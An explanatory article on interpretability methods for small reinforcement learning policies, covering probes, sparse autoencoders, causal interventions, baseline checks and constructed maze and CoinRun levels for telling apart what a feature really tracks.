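# Testing whether a readable feature in a small reinforcement learning policy drives its behaviour

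## What a feature is and what it takes to drive behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a computer program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. Some outcomes earn a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that actions leading to reward become more likely. The agent chooses its actions using a *policy*, a function that takes in what the agent observes and gives a probability for each available action. In most current work, the policy is a neural network. Researchers who look inside one often find a quantity that tracks something a person can name, such as the location of the goal. The policy may not use that quantity to find the goal, because a trained network can contain many quantities that correlate with its behaviour but don't influence it. To test whether a quantity influences behaviour, an experimenter has to change it from outside and observe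 what the policy then does. Mazes and simple video games suit such experiments because anyone can see on the screen where the goal is and which way the agent went.

### From screen to action

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, later examined the internals of one of these networks. At each step, the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour image of the maze and processes it with fifteen convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters over its input and produces a stack of grids, called channels, each of which shows where one filter responded. The network then outputs five probabilities, for moving up, right, down or left and for doing nothing. Reaching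 the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, adjusted the network's 3.5 million parameters over 200 million steps in 100,000 generated mazes.

Agents for Atari video games can be smaller still. Norton (2026) describes one in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* that receives four frames of the screen at a time. Three convolutional layers, which keep their random starting weights, turn the frames into 3,136 numbers and pass them to a layer of 64 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Norton calls a unit dead if this result is negative for every screen, so that the unit always outputs zero. In one agent that played Pong at expert level, only three of the 64 units were alive, which left three candidates for a feature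 in that layer.

The numbers inside a hidden layer are its activations. For any hidden layer, the network up to that layer turns an observation *o* into a list of activations *h*, and the later layers turn *h* into the action probabilities π(*a* | *o*). An *intervention* is a change to *h* after which the later layers run as usual.

### Four ways to pick out a feature

A *feature* is a quantity computed from a hidden layer and given a readable *label*. The label is a statement of what the quantity stands for, such as "the goal is above the agent".

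The simplest way to find a feature is to look at single units or whole channels. The maze network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Channel 55 has positive values where the cheese is, and when Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, the positive values moved with it. They found eleven such channels by eye.

Sometimes no single unit matches a label, but a combination of units predicts it. A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict the label from the activations *h*. A linear probe computes *w* · *h* + *b*. Its weight vector *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the feature is how far *h* extends along that direction. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies probes to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent has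 a memory laid out like the board. From one position in this memory at a time, a probe predicts in which direction the agent will next step onto the matching square, or that it never will.

A probe's error also puts a number on how much information the activations hold. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses a standard inequality:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − L

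Here Z is the label and H(Z) is its entropy, the uncertainty about it in bits. H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known, and L is the probe's expected cross-entropy loss. If the goal lies to the left and to the right equally often, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe loss of 0.2 bits means the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the side. The formula describes what an outsider can extract from *h* and does not include the layers after it.

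The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) answers a different difficulty. One unit often responds to several things, and one quantity often spreads over several units, because, as *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates. An SAE is a separate network that tries to pull these quantities apart. Its encoder turns *h* into a longer list *z* of numbers, the latents, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from the few that are active. In a common version, training minimises

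‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. A person then looks at the situations in which a latent is active and gives it a label.

The SAE can mislead before any test of the policy begins. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies an agent that plays a rule-finding game, adds a training term that rewards the SAE when a linear model can predict the agent's action scores from *z*. This favours latents that correlate with the action, so a strong correlation is partly a result of how the SAE was trained. A latent can also match a feature's direction without responding to the feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched latents to features by comparing their directions, then intervened on every match with a cosine of at least 0.90, the usual threshold. Up to 77 per cent of these features were causally inert in a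 degraded SAE, and 9 per cent in a well-trained one. The latent never became active when the feature was present, in some cases even though the two directions agreed almost perfectly.

Finally, one can subtract one activation from another, which needs no training at all. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at its starting square, and called the difference a "cheese vector":

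v = h(maze with cheese) − h(same maze, no cheese)

The label comes from the contrast the experimenter chose. *v* also includes anything else that changes in the layer when the cheese disappears, perhaps including an estimate of future reward.

### Observing a value and setting it

A falling barometer predicts a storm, but nobody brings on a storm by turning the needle, because air pressure moves both. The philosopher James Woodward uses the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* (2023), a survey of the idea that X causes Y if changing X in the right way is a way of changing Y. A notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl keeps the two situations apart. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases in which X happens to have the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x. For the barometer:

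P(storm | reading = low) ≠ P(storm)

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm)

Changing X carelessly proves nothing about whether it causes Y, so Woodward sets four conditions on an intervention. First, it must take full control of X, so that the earlier layers no longer influence its value. Second, it must affect Y only through X. A drug trial breaks this condition when patients recover because they took a pill, whatever was in it, and an edit to the goal feature breaks it when the edit also corrupts the network's information about where the walls are. Third, the choice of intervention must not depend on anything that affects Y by another route, as it would if an experimenter set the feature to "left" only in mazes where the mouse was already going left. Fourth, all other causes of Y must keep their values, except those on the path from X to Y. Adding a vector to the activations, as people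 do with the cheese vector, does not fully meet the first condition, because the old value of X still affects the new one.

The size of an effect is then a difference between two settings of X against a fixed background. For a policy, the background is the observation. With F for the feature and f and f′ for two of its values, the effect on the probability of action *a* is

Δ(a; o) = π(a | o, do(F = f′)) − π(a | o, do(F = f))

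If F already takes the value f on *o*, setting F to f changes nothing, and the last term is the ordinary probability of the action.

This is much easier to measure in networks than in people. A doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient, but an experimenter can run the same observation through the same weights with and without the edit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that experiments on networks are perfectly reproducible and that experimenters can intervene at any point in the computation. Still, a pair of runs supports only a narrow conclusion. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate three questions: whether A is associated with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in this particular case. Evidence on an easier question does not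 settle a harder one, and a result from one pass through the network does not by itself carry over to other inputs.

### Two units that look the same

A policy small enough to compute by hand makes the difference concrete. The goal lies on side *s*, which is −1 for left and +1 for right, equally often. The hidden layer has two units, A = *s* and B = *s*. The agent can go left or right, and

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2A + 0B))

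Someone who only records activations and action probabilities cannot tell A from B. Both stand at +1 whenever the policy favours right and at −1 whenever it favours left, without exception. P(right) is 0.88 in the one case and 0.12 in the other, so each unit comes with an observed difference of 0.76. Setting the units by hand separates them at once:

| What the experimenter does | P(right), goal on the left | P(right), goal on the right |
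|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Sets A to its mean, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sets B to its mean, 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Sets A to −1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Sets B to −1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

With the goal on the right, setting A to 0 lowers P(right) from 0.88 to 0.50, an effect of −0.38. Setting B to 0 has no effect. With the goal on the left, setting A to 0 raises P(right) by 0.38, so the mean effect on P(right) over both kinds of level is zero. Averaging the probability of moving towards the goal avoids this cancellation, because that probability falls by 0.38 in both kinds of level.

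A linear probe trained on both units with the usual penalty on large weights would not have found the difference, because A and B predict the side equally well and so get equal weight. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports the same problem in a language model that had to judge factual statements truthfully or deceptively. It describes interventions on groups of SAE features from the model's activations and on random controls, and concludes that many of the features with weight in the probe worked as readouts and did not drive the behaviour.

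In the constructed policy, we can tell from the 0 in front of B that B does not affect the action. When several nonlinear layers lie between a feature and the action, no single weight is enough to determine whether the feature has an effect.

### How a feature can follow behaviour without driving it

A common cause, as in the barometer example, arises easily in a network because every unit draws on the same observation. Suppose a corridor opens to the right of the mouse. Some units respond to the pixels that show it and raise the probability of going right. Others may respond to the same pixels but feed only the *value* output, which Proximal Policy Optimization also trains. This output estimates the reward still to come and is used for training, not for choosing actions. A unit that feeds only the value output can predict the next move very well, but changing its activation does not change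 the move.

Unit B holds a copy of the quantity on which the policy acts, but the later layers give it no weight. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this possibility, that later layers may never use the property a probe decodes, as one reason an accurate probe does not establish causal relevance. Eleven channels of the maze network track the cheese, so duplicates are not unusual, and experiments are needed to measure how much each channel contributes.

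The decision may also cause the feature. Once earlier layers have nearly settled the action, a late unit may just respond to that decision. The same thing can happen across time. An Atari agent that receives four frames at once can have a unit that detects that the paddle in Breakout has been moving right. The paddle moved right because the policy chose right a moment ago, and the policy will often choose right again for the same reason. The unit is then an effect of the last action and predicts the next one very well, whether or not the policy uses it.

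The remaining possibility is that the training task leads us to mislabel the unit. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin, and always put the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they then moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end. On the training levels, "the coin is to the right" and "the end of the level is to the right" are always true together, so a unit that tracks one also tracks the other. Unlike the barometer, the copy and the by-product, such a unit may really drive the action, but its label is wrong, and editing the unit on training levels will not reveal the error.

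CoinRun also shows why it matters which output one calls behaviour. The value output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to it. Langosco and colleagues then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The value output peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases in which it got there. A feature labelled "the wall is near" could therefore strongly affect the value output while having very little effect on the choice of action.

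### Four claims of rising strength

Someone who writes that a policy "uses" a unit labelled "the goal is on the right" may have any of these in mind:

1. The unit carries the information. From its value one can predict on which side the goal lies.
2. Changing the unit changes the action.
3. The action changes in the way the label predicts. Set the unit to its value for a goal on the left, and the agent goes left.
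4. The policy relies on the unit in this way in ordinary operation.

Unit B carries the information and that is all. Unit A passes on every count.

Finding that a change to a unit changes the action is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the unit may have no effect in ordinary play. One of Norton's dead units, for example, outputs zero on every screen, so it carries no information and normally sends nothing to the later layers. But its outgoing weights need not be zero. If an experimenter forces the unit to a positive value, those weights take effect and the action probabilities may well change.

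Live features can pass the same test for reasons that have little to do with their labels. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes experiments on robot policies in which researchers picked SAE features that line up with particular events in a task, set them to zero, and let the robot continue. Success rates fell, but they fell by nearly the same amount on tasks the features did not target, which suggests that many of these features are involved in handling objects in general. Zeroing the features did affect behaviour, but the results did not support their specific labels.

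Harding proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property: they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and they can misrepresent it. To test the second, an experimenter reduces the information, leaves the activations otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. The rest must stay unchanged because the same activations can hold information about several properties. If an edit removes the position of the cheese but also scrambles the position of the walls, the mouse will turn the wrong way, and the experimenter will attribute the error to the cheese even if the walls caused it. Harding makes the condition exact with probes for the other properties. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between their predictions before and after the edit should be close to zero.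 She grants that this is demanding and that people will have to relax it in practice.

The criterion of misrepresentation is close to the claim about the label. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, patching information about a property into the activations for an input without it should predictably make the model more likely to mistake the input for one that has the property. In the constructed policy, the equivalent test is to set A to −1 while the goal is on the right. P(right) then drops to 0.12, the same as when the goal really is on the left. Philosophers disagree about whether representation requires this. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the criterion because representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything, and objects that tying the verdict to one task makes it less general. The dispute matters little for whether a feature drives behaviour. Whether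 or not A counts as a representation, an agent that turns left when A takes its "left" value is better evidence for the label than an agent that merely turns somewhere else. The concern about generality matters more for the measured effect, which is established only for the set of mazes tested.

An effect that matches a feature's label may not show that the policy relies on the feature. Suppose that P(right) depends on a unit with a weight of 2, exactly as it does on A, but that the unit stays within 0.01 of zero during play. Setting the unit to 1 raises P(right) from 0.50 to 0.88, in the direction the label predicts, but during play the unit never changes the probability by more than about half a percentage point. Evidence of reliance therefore has to come from values the feature takes while the policy runs on the kind of levels it ordinarily meets.

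## Checking that the feature belongs to the trained policy

A probe can score highly, and an SAE can produce a latent with an obvious label, even if the policy has learned nothing about the feature. The feature may already be visible in the observation, random weights may carry it into the hidden layer, or the probe or SAE may be flexible enough to produce the result on its own. Five checks test these explanations before anyone edits an activation.

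| Check | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Train the same probe on the raw observation | The label was just as easy to read before the network processed anything |
| Run the same search on an untrained network of the same shape | Random weights are enough to produce the feature |
| Train the same probe on arbitrary labels | The probe could learn almost any label from this layer |
| Train an SAE with some parts frozen at random values | An SAE would score as well without learning its features |
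| Repeat with other random seeds | The feature appeared by luck in one run |

### Probing the raw observation

If a network computes *h* from the current observation *o* alone, then *h* cannot contain more information about a label Z than *o* does:

I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; o)

A network's layers can rearrange the information in an observation so that a linear probe can read it, but a linear probe can read some features directly from the observation. Suppose the observation marks the mouse on one grid and the cheese on another. A linear probe can weight each square of the cheese grid by its column number and each square of the mouse grid by minus its column number. The sum is positive exactly when the cheese is further right, so a perfect probe for "the cheese is to the right" on a hidden layer is no evidence that the network computed anything. However, no weighted sum of squares gives "the shortest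 path starts to the right", because that depends on how the walls fit together. If a linear probe can read that from a hidden layer, earlier layers have done part of the computation.

*Searching for Goals* describes an agent that did not pass this check. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft that rewards achievements such as gathering materials and making tools. It is a transformer with about 5 million parameters that reads a symbolic description of its surroundings and draws on a buffer of past observations. After the agent had trained for a billion steps, the author fitted linear probes to its activations to predict the next achievement it would complete, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were highly accurate, but probes on the raw observation were just as accurate, since the agent's surroundings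 and inventory often make it obvious what to do next. The author also added the probes' weight vectors to the activations to try to steer the agent towards other goals, but its goals did not change.

The author concludes that the agent does not linearly represent these goals. The tie between the probes alone does not establish this. In the two-unit policy above, a single pixel might show which side the goal is on. A probe on the raw observation would then be perfect, but unit A would still determine the action. A tie only means that the probe's accuracy is not evidence of a learned feature. The failed steering is better evidence, but it tested only the directions the probes found, and later layers may read the same information along other directions.

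A second experiment on the same agent did change what it pursued. The author trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each on a single reward such as killing cows or making torches, then moved only the most-changed weights back into the original. Moving between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copies on the new tasks. The author interprets this as evidence that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, and sees no sign of long-term planning towards a goal that could be swapped for another.

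The raw-observation probe needs enough input for a fair comparison. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* trained Sokoban probes, along with raw-observation baselines, on one square or a 3 by 3 patch. A hidden layer's activations at one square may hold information that earlier layers brought in from across the board, but a raw-observation probe of the same size sees only that square. Adding a baseline that sees the whole board separates information the network has only moved from information it has processed.

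### Searching an untrained network

Random weights can preserve useful information about the input. Norton's expert Pong agent received all its information about the screen through random convolutional layers, so these must have preserved enough about the ball and the paddles for expert play. Convolution also preserves spatial layout. If a random filter happens to respond to yellow, its channel will be positive wherever the yellow cheese is in the maze, even without training.

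In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love compared the spatial information that can be read from trained and untrained networks. They moved a simulated camera around a virtual laboratory room, recorded views in 24 directions from each of 289 locations, and fed the views to networks designed to recognise objects, some trained to do so and others with random weights. Linear regression on the hidden activations could estimate the camera's location, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall. Even with untrained networks, the estimates were better than guesses that ignored the image, although an untrained version of one network, VGG-16, did worse than the trained version. Many units also met criteria that neuroscientists use to identify place cells, head-direction cells and border cells in animals' brains, and the untrained networks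 contained such units too.

The researchers then removed the units with the strongest spatial responses and refitted the regression on the rest. Its accuracy hardly changed, even when they removed a large proportion, and removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest regression weights reduced accuracy more, but some spatial information remained. A unit can therefore look like a place cell without being especially important for predicting location.

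In the reviews eLife published with the paper, one reviewer objected that this does not test whether such units matter for navigation. The networks did not navigate, and the researchers fitted a new regression after each removal, which could use whatever information was left. The reviewer asked them to remove the spatially tuned units from a network that performs a navigation task. The reviewer also argued that a control proves little until someone shows that the real observations are no better than the control. The researchers replied that they were offering a null hypothesis for claims about special cell types and had not meant their networks as a model of the brain.

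We can use the second objection to decide how to apply the check to a policy. Suppose eleven channels of a trained maze network track the cheese by some fixed criterion. We apply the same criterion to perhaps ten networks of the same shape with fresh random weights. If each has between seven and twelve such channels, the trained network's eleven are unremarkable. If each has none or one, training produced most of the eleven. Visual judgements are harder to compare this way, so it helps to define the criterion as a number first, such as the correlation between the brightest position in the channel and the position of the cheese.

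A feature that random networks also contain may still drive the policy. In Norton's agents, the encoder is random, but the trained layers after it learned to use its output to choose actions. For such a feature, the check shows that the policy did not learn to compute it. An intervention is needed to test whether the policy learned to use it.

### Training the probe on arbitrary labels

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced this check in 2019 for language models, under the name "control tasks". They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which the word kept in every sentence, and trained a probe to predict the labels. A probe can only succeed at this by memorising which word has which label. The difference between its two scores is its selectivity:

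selectivity = accuracy on the real label − accuracy on the arbitrary label

For a maze policy, the equivalent control is to label each square of the maze "red" or "blue" at random and train the probe to predict the colour of the square that holds the cheese. Each square must keep its colour from one maze to the next. If every maze got a new random colour, no probe could do better than 50 per cent on new mazes, and the control would show only how easily the probe overfits. A linear probe on the 32,768 activations halfway through the maze network can fit any two-way labelling of up to 32,769 mazes, barring coincidences in the activations, so its accuracy on the training mazes is uninformative.

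Suppose a probe reaches 98 per cent on "the cheese is in the right half of the maze" and 95 per cent on a control task that gives each square a random colour. The selectivity is only 3 points, so the probe learns the halves barely better than an arbitrary labelling. We should expect this if the layer has a channel that is positive exactly where the cheese is, because any labelling of the squares is then a weighted sum of activations. Such a layer represents the position of the cheese, and the probe adds the rule that turns positions into halves. A more restricted probe that reached 94 per cent on the halves and 58 per cent on the colours would be better evidence that the layer itself separates left from right.

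### Freezing parts of an SAE

An SAE has far more freedom than a linear probe, because it chooses thousands of features and a person labels them afterwards. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data, building each activation from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They gave the SAEs matching numbers, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real networks, the SAEs accounted for 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each input, recovered 43 per cent. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common directions. If this holds in policies,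 an SAE could easily miss a feature for an enemy that the agent seldom meets, so the absence of a latent would be weak evidence that the policy lacks the feature.

For real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. The first has a frozen decoder, so the directions from which it rebuilds the activations stay at their random starting values and only the rest of the SAE learns. In the second, these directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The third has a frozen encoder, so random weights largely determine when each latent becomes active.

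The activations came from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. To score interpretability, one copy of a language model described a latent from examples, and another used the description to predict when the latent would be active. The best handicapped SAE scored 0.87 and the ordinary SAE scored 0.90. On sparse probing, which measures how well the single most relevant latent predicts a concept, the handicapped SAE scored 0.69 and the ordinary one 0.72. In causal editing, the experimenters replaced some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model answered that Paris is in Japan but still answered that its people speak French. The handicapped SAE scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72.

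These comparisons take the best handicapped version for each measure. The full results for one SAE design and one layer of Gemma are less even:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing score is the average of two parts: whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, or about 0.5 overall. With a frozen decoder, the edits were therefore only slightly better than no edit, and the ordinary SAE was clearly better. The version that matched it is also not very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can be written as

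d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where *r* is the random start and *u* is a perpendicular direction that training can choose freely. Such a direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. The result still shows that an SAE can score well when none of its directions lies close to a real feature, but it does not show that random directions are as good as learned ones. Across all layers, models and designs, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing.

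These numbers may not hold for small policies, but the procedure works for any SAE and may matter more in small layers, because a random direction is more likely to resemble a given feature when there are fewer dimensions. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, and the closest of that many random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with a given feature. In a layer of 64 units with 2,048 latents, which is the same ratio, the closest typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.4. Random directions can therefore be more useful to an SAE on a small policy, so a good score means less until it is compared with the scores of frozen versions trained on the same activations.

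### SAEs on small agents

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* shows where such a baseline would help. The agent must work out which of two hidden rules assigns shapes to four buckets. For each shape and each bucket, the researchers selected latents that were right at least 80 per cent of the time when active. On average, at least one selected latent was active in 89 per cent of the decisions that involved the shape or bucket in question. The study has no comparison with a random SAE or an untrained agent, and some latents will pass such a filter by chance. Suppose the agent chooses each bucket a quarter of the time and a latent is active on five decisions at random. The chance that at least four of the five involve a given bucket is

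5 × (1/4)⁴ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁵ = 1/64

Out of 8,000 such latents, about 125 would pass. Among 10,000 decisions, these latents could cover up to a fifth of the decisions that involve the bucket. The reported coverage is much higher, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Testing a frozen SAE would show how much of the coverage chance does explain.

In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) trained SAEs on a small deep Q-network, which estimates how much reward will follow each action and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Some of the SAEs' latents were interpretable, but many were dead. SAEs trained on the most effective Q-networks tended to have a consistent number of dead latents, and DuPlessie suggests that the live ones may reflect the "true" number of features that the task needs. Norton's experiments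 give a reason for caution, because they show that the number of units that survive depends on the offset of a layer's input, roughly how far its average lies from zero. When Norton raised the offset of an SAE's input to four or eight times its usual value, most of the units that ended up dead had been alive at the start, and most of those died within the first 50 training steps. Two networks that learned equally well can therefore have different numbers of dead units.

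In slides titled *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie describes a Q-network with 880,000 parameters that runs from nearby ghosts and heads for power-ups when ghosts chase it. One feature becomes active in similar game states and, according to the slides, encourages the network to move in certain directions. The checks in this section apply to the correlation between the feature and those game states. Testing whether the feature affects movement requires an intervention.

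### Latents that match a feature and do nothing

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, looked for latents with clear labels and tested their effects. They trained small transformers, with two blocks and 128 dimensions, on artificial languages with known grammars. In a language of arithmetic expressions, one latent was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. If the model used this latent to count, forcing it high should have made the model stop after one more expression. They set it to its largest observed magnitude, to zero and to the negative of that magnitude. In each case, the model still added the number of expressions each sequence needed, which was four, one, two or eight.

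One latent, in a network trained on a simplified version of English, was active only on adjectives. Only certain words can follow an adjective in that grammar, so the latent should have affected the next word. But setting it to values across its whole range had essentially no effect on which parts of speech the network produced or how often its sentences were grammatical. Like the other latent, it came from a trained network and matched something the network needed for its task.

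Menon and colleagues then added a penalty to the SAE's training. It applies when they blend the latents of two words and the model's output differs from the same blend of its two original outputs. Some of the new latents, for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, did affect the next word as expected. The method favoured parts of speech whose possible successors are the same everywhere in a sentence, and it found no such latents in the arithmetic language. Sentences also became much less grammatical once the latents had a substantial effect, so the edits were changing more than the labelled property.

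How often matched features are inert depends on the quality of the SAE. In the toy-model test in *I Ran a Causal Test on Sparse Autoencoders* (mohamed_bal, 2026), 17 of 22 matched features (77 per cent) were inert in a deliberately weak SAE, compared with 2 of 22 in the best one. With so few features, the result for the best SAE is compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 29 per cent.

### Repeating over seeds

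The policy and the probe or SAE each have a random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. If a feature disappears when we retrain the probe or SAE with a new seed on the same policy, it probably depends partly on the method that found it. If the feature disappears when we train a new policy with a different seed, it may still have been real in the first policy, but we couldn't safely use it to make a claim about how agents learn the task. The second test takes much longer because it requires training the policy again.

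Repeating a comparison with different seeds also shows whether a difference is larger than the variation between seeds. In the comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, the ordinary SAE scored 0.721 on sparse probing with a standard deviation of 0.026 over three seeds, and the best frozen version scored 0.692 with a standard deviation of 0.014. The gap of 0.029 is about as large as the ordinary SAE's standard deviation. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same principle to test the measures themselves. Its experiments include four variants of one SAE design, with three seeds each, to separate real differences between variants from noise. The experiments showed that some standard scores fall as an SAE trains.

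Two SAEs can get similar scores without finding the same features, a problem that *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises in its subtitle. Checking whether the features are the same requires matching each latent in one SAE with the most similar latent in the other and measuring their similarity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely report such a measure. In its experiments on language models, when SAEs had more consistent features, the explanations of those features were also more similar. The numbering of latents and channels is arbitrary, so a second maze policy that tracks the cheese need not do so in channel 55.

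The *Searching for Goals* experiments combine repetition with a chance baseline. The author retrained the Craftax agent on each new reward with five different environment seeds and looked for weights that were among the most-changed 0.5 per cent every time. If the five sets were random, the expected number of shared weights would be

5,000,000 × 0.005⁵ ≈ 0.00002

The real sets overlapped substantially. The weights that changed were therefore related to the reward, and were not an accident of one run.

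### What a feature can pass and still not do

Unit B of the two-unit policy could pass every check that applies to it and still have zero weight on the action. Suppose that no linear probe can read the side of the goal from the image, that untrained networks don't contain that information, that the probe does badly on arbitrary labels, and that every newly trained policy has a unit like B. These results would show that B is a product of training, but it might, for example, serve only the value output.

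The checks also cannot correct a wrong label. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the end of the level, so a probe for "the coin is to the right" is also a probe for "the end of the level is to the right". Both labels give identical scores on the trained network, the untrained network and the raw observation, whatever the seed. Only levels that put the coin somewhere else can separate the two.

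## Telling rival labels apart with constructed levels

When two variables vary together in the training task, as the positions of the coin and the end of the level do in CoinRun, an experimenter has to build levels that separate them to find out which one a feature follows.

A short inequality shows how little ordinary data can do. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two rival labels, each true or false in any given situation, and let F be the feature, also read as true or false. F can agree with one label more often than with the other only in situations where the labels differ, so

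|P(F = Z₁) − P(F = Z₂)| ≤ P(Z₁ ≠ Z₂)

If the labels differ in one situation in a hundred, a sample of 10,000 situations contains about 100 that can help choose between them, but it contains none if the labels never differ. Probes have the same weakness. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict a concept but are not causally necessary for it.

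### A mouse with two destinations

The maze policy is a good practice case because the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner during its training. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of maze networks, varying the size of the top-right region where the cheese could appear. Mini and colleagues studied the network trained with cheese only in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. In its training mazes, the way to the cheese and the way to the corner were therefore the same until the last few steps. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it, sometimes goes to the corner instead, and occasionally gets stuck elsewhere.

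Mini and colleagues use the term "decision square" for the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. They ran the policy in 5,239 mazes that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes.

They then asked which distances in the maze predict the mouse's choice, but the variables were again correlated. Mazes with a long walk to the cheese also tend to have a long straight-line distance to it, and two of the distances had a correlation of 0.886. On its own, a larger number of steps between the cheese and the corner went with fewer visits to the cheese, but in a regression on six distances this variable took the opposite sign. Three distances kept their signs across 2,000 random splits of the data, and together they predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy.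 Even with stable signs, a regression cannot establish that the policy responds to these distances.

A pair of mazes gave more direct evidence. The straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese and to the corner were the same in both, but the walk to the cheese was much longer in one. In that maze, the policy was far less likely to pursue the cheese. One pair is only an illustration, but testing many such pairs would measure the effect of walking distance without the regression's difficulties.

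### Building the levels

The smallest useful edit moves a single wall. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one route joins any two squares. Opening a wall creates a loop, and closing a passage elsewhere on that loop leaves a single route again. If the mouse is on that loop, its first step towards the cheese can change from up to right, even though the mouse, the cheese and the corner stay in place. When that happens, comparing the original and edited levels separates the label "the route to the cheese starts upwards" from "the cheese is higher on the screen than the mouse". The comparison may not separate the route to the cheese from the route to the corner, because moving the wall can redirect both.

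Moving the cheese without changing the walls does separate those two. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a simplified version of the same task, distinguishes edits that change a wall or the mouse's starting square from edits that move the cheese. It also points out that a changed wall can cut the mouse off from the cheese, so an experimenter should check that every edited maze is still solvable.

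Hand-built levels can test a hypothesis about the whole policy before anyone looks at a channel. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed the cheese from a maze and found that the same network still moved up with a probability above 80 per cent. This could be a habit of moving up or a pull towards the top-right corner. To tell these apart, they drew a maze in which the route to the corner began with a step to the left, but the network could also go up. It went left with a probability of 96 per cent, which a general habit of moving up cannot explain, at least in this maze. They report one maze for each question, which is enough to refute the claim that the policy always goes up but not to estimate how often it heads for the corner.

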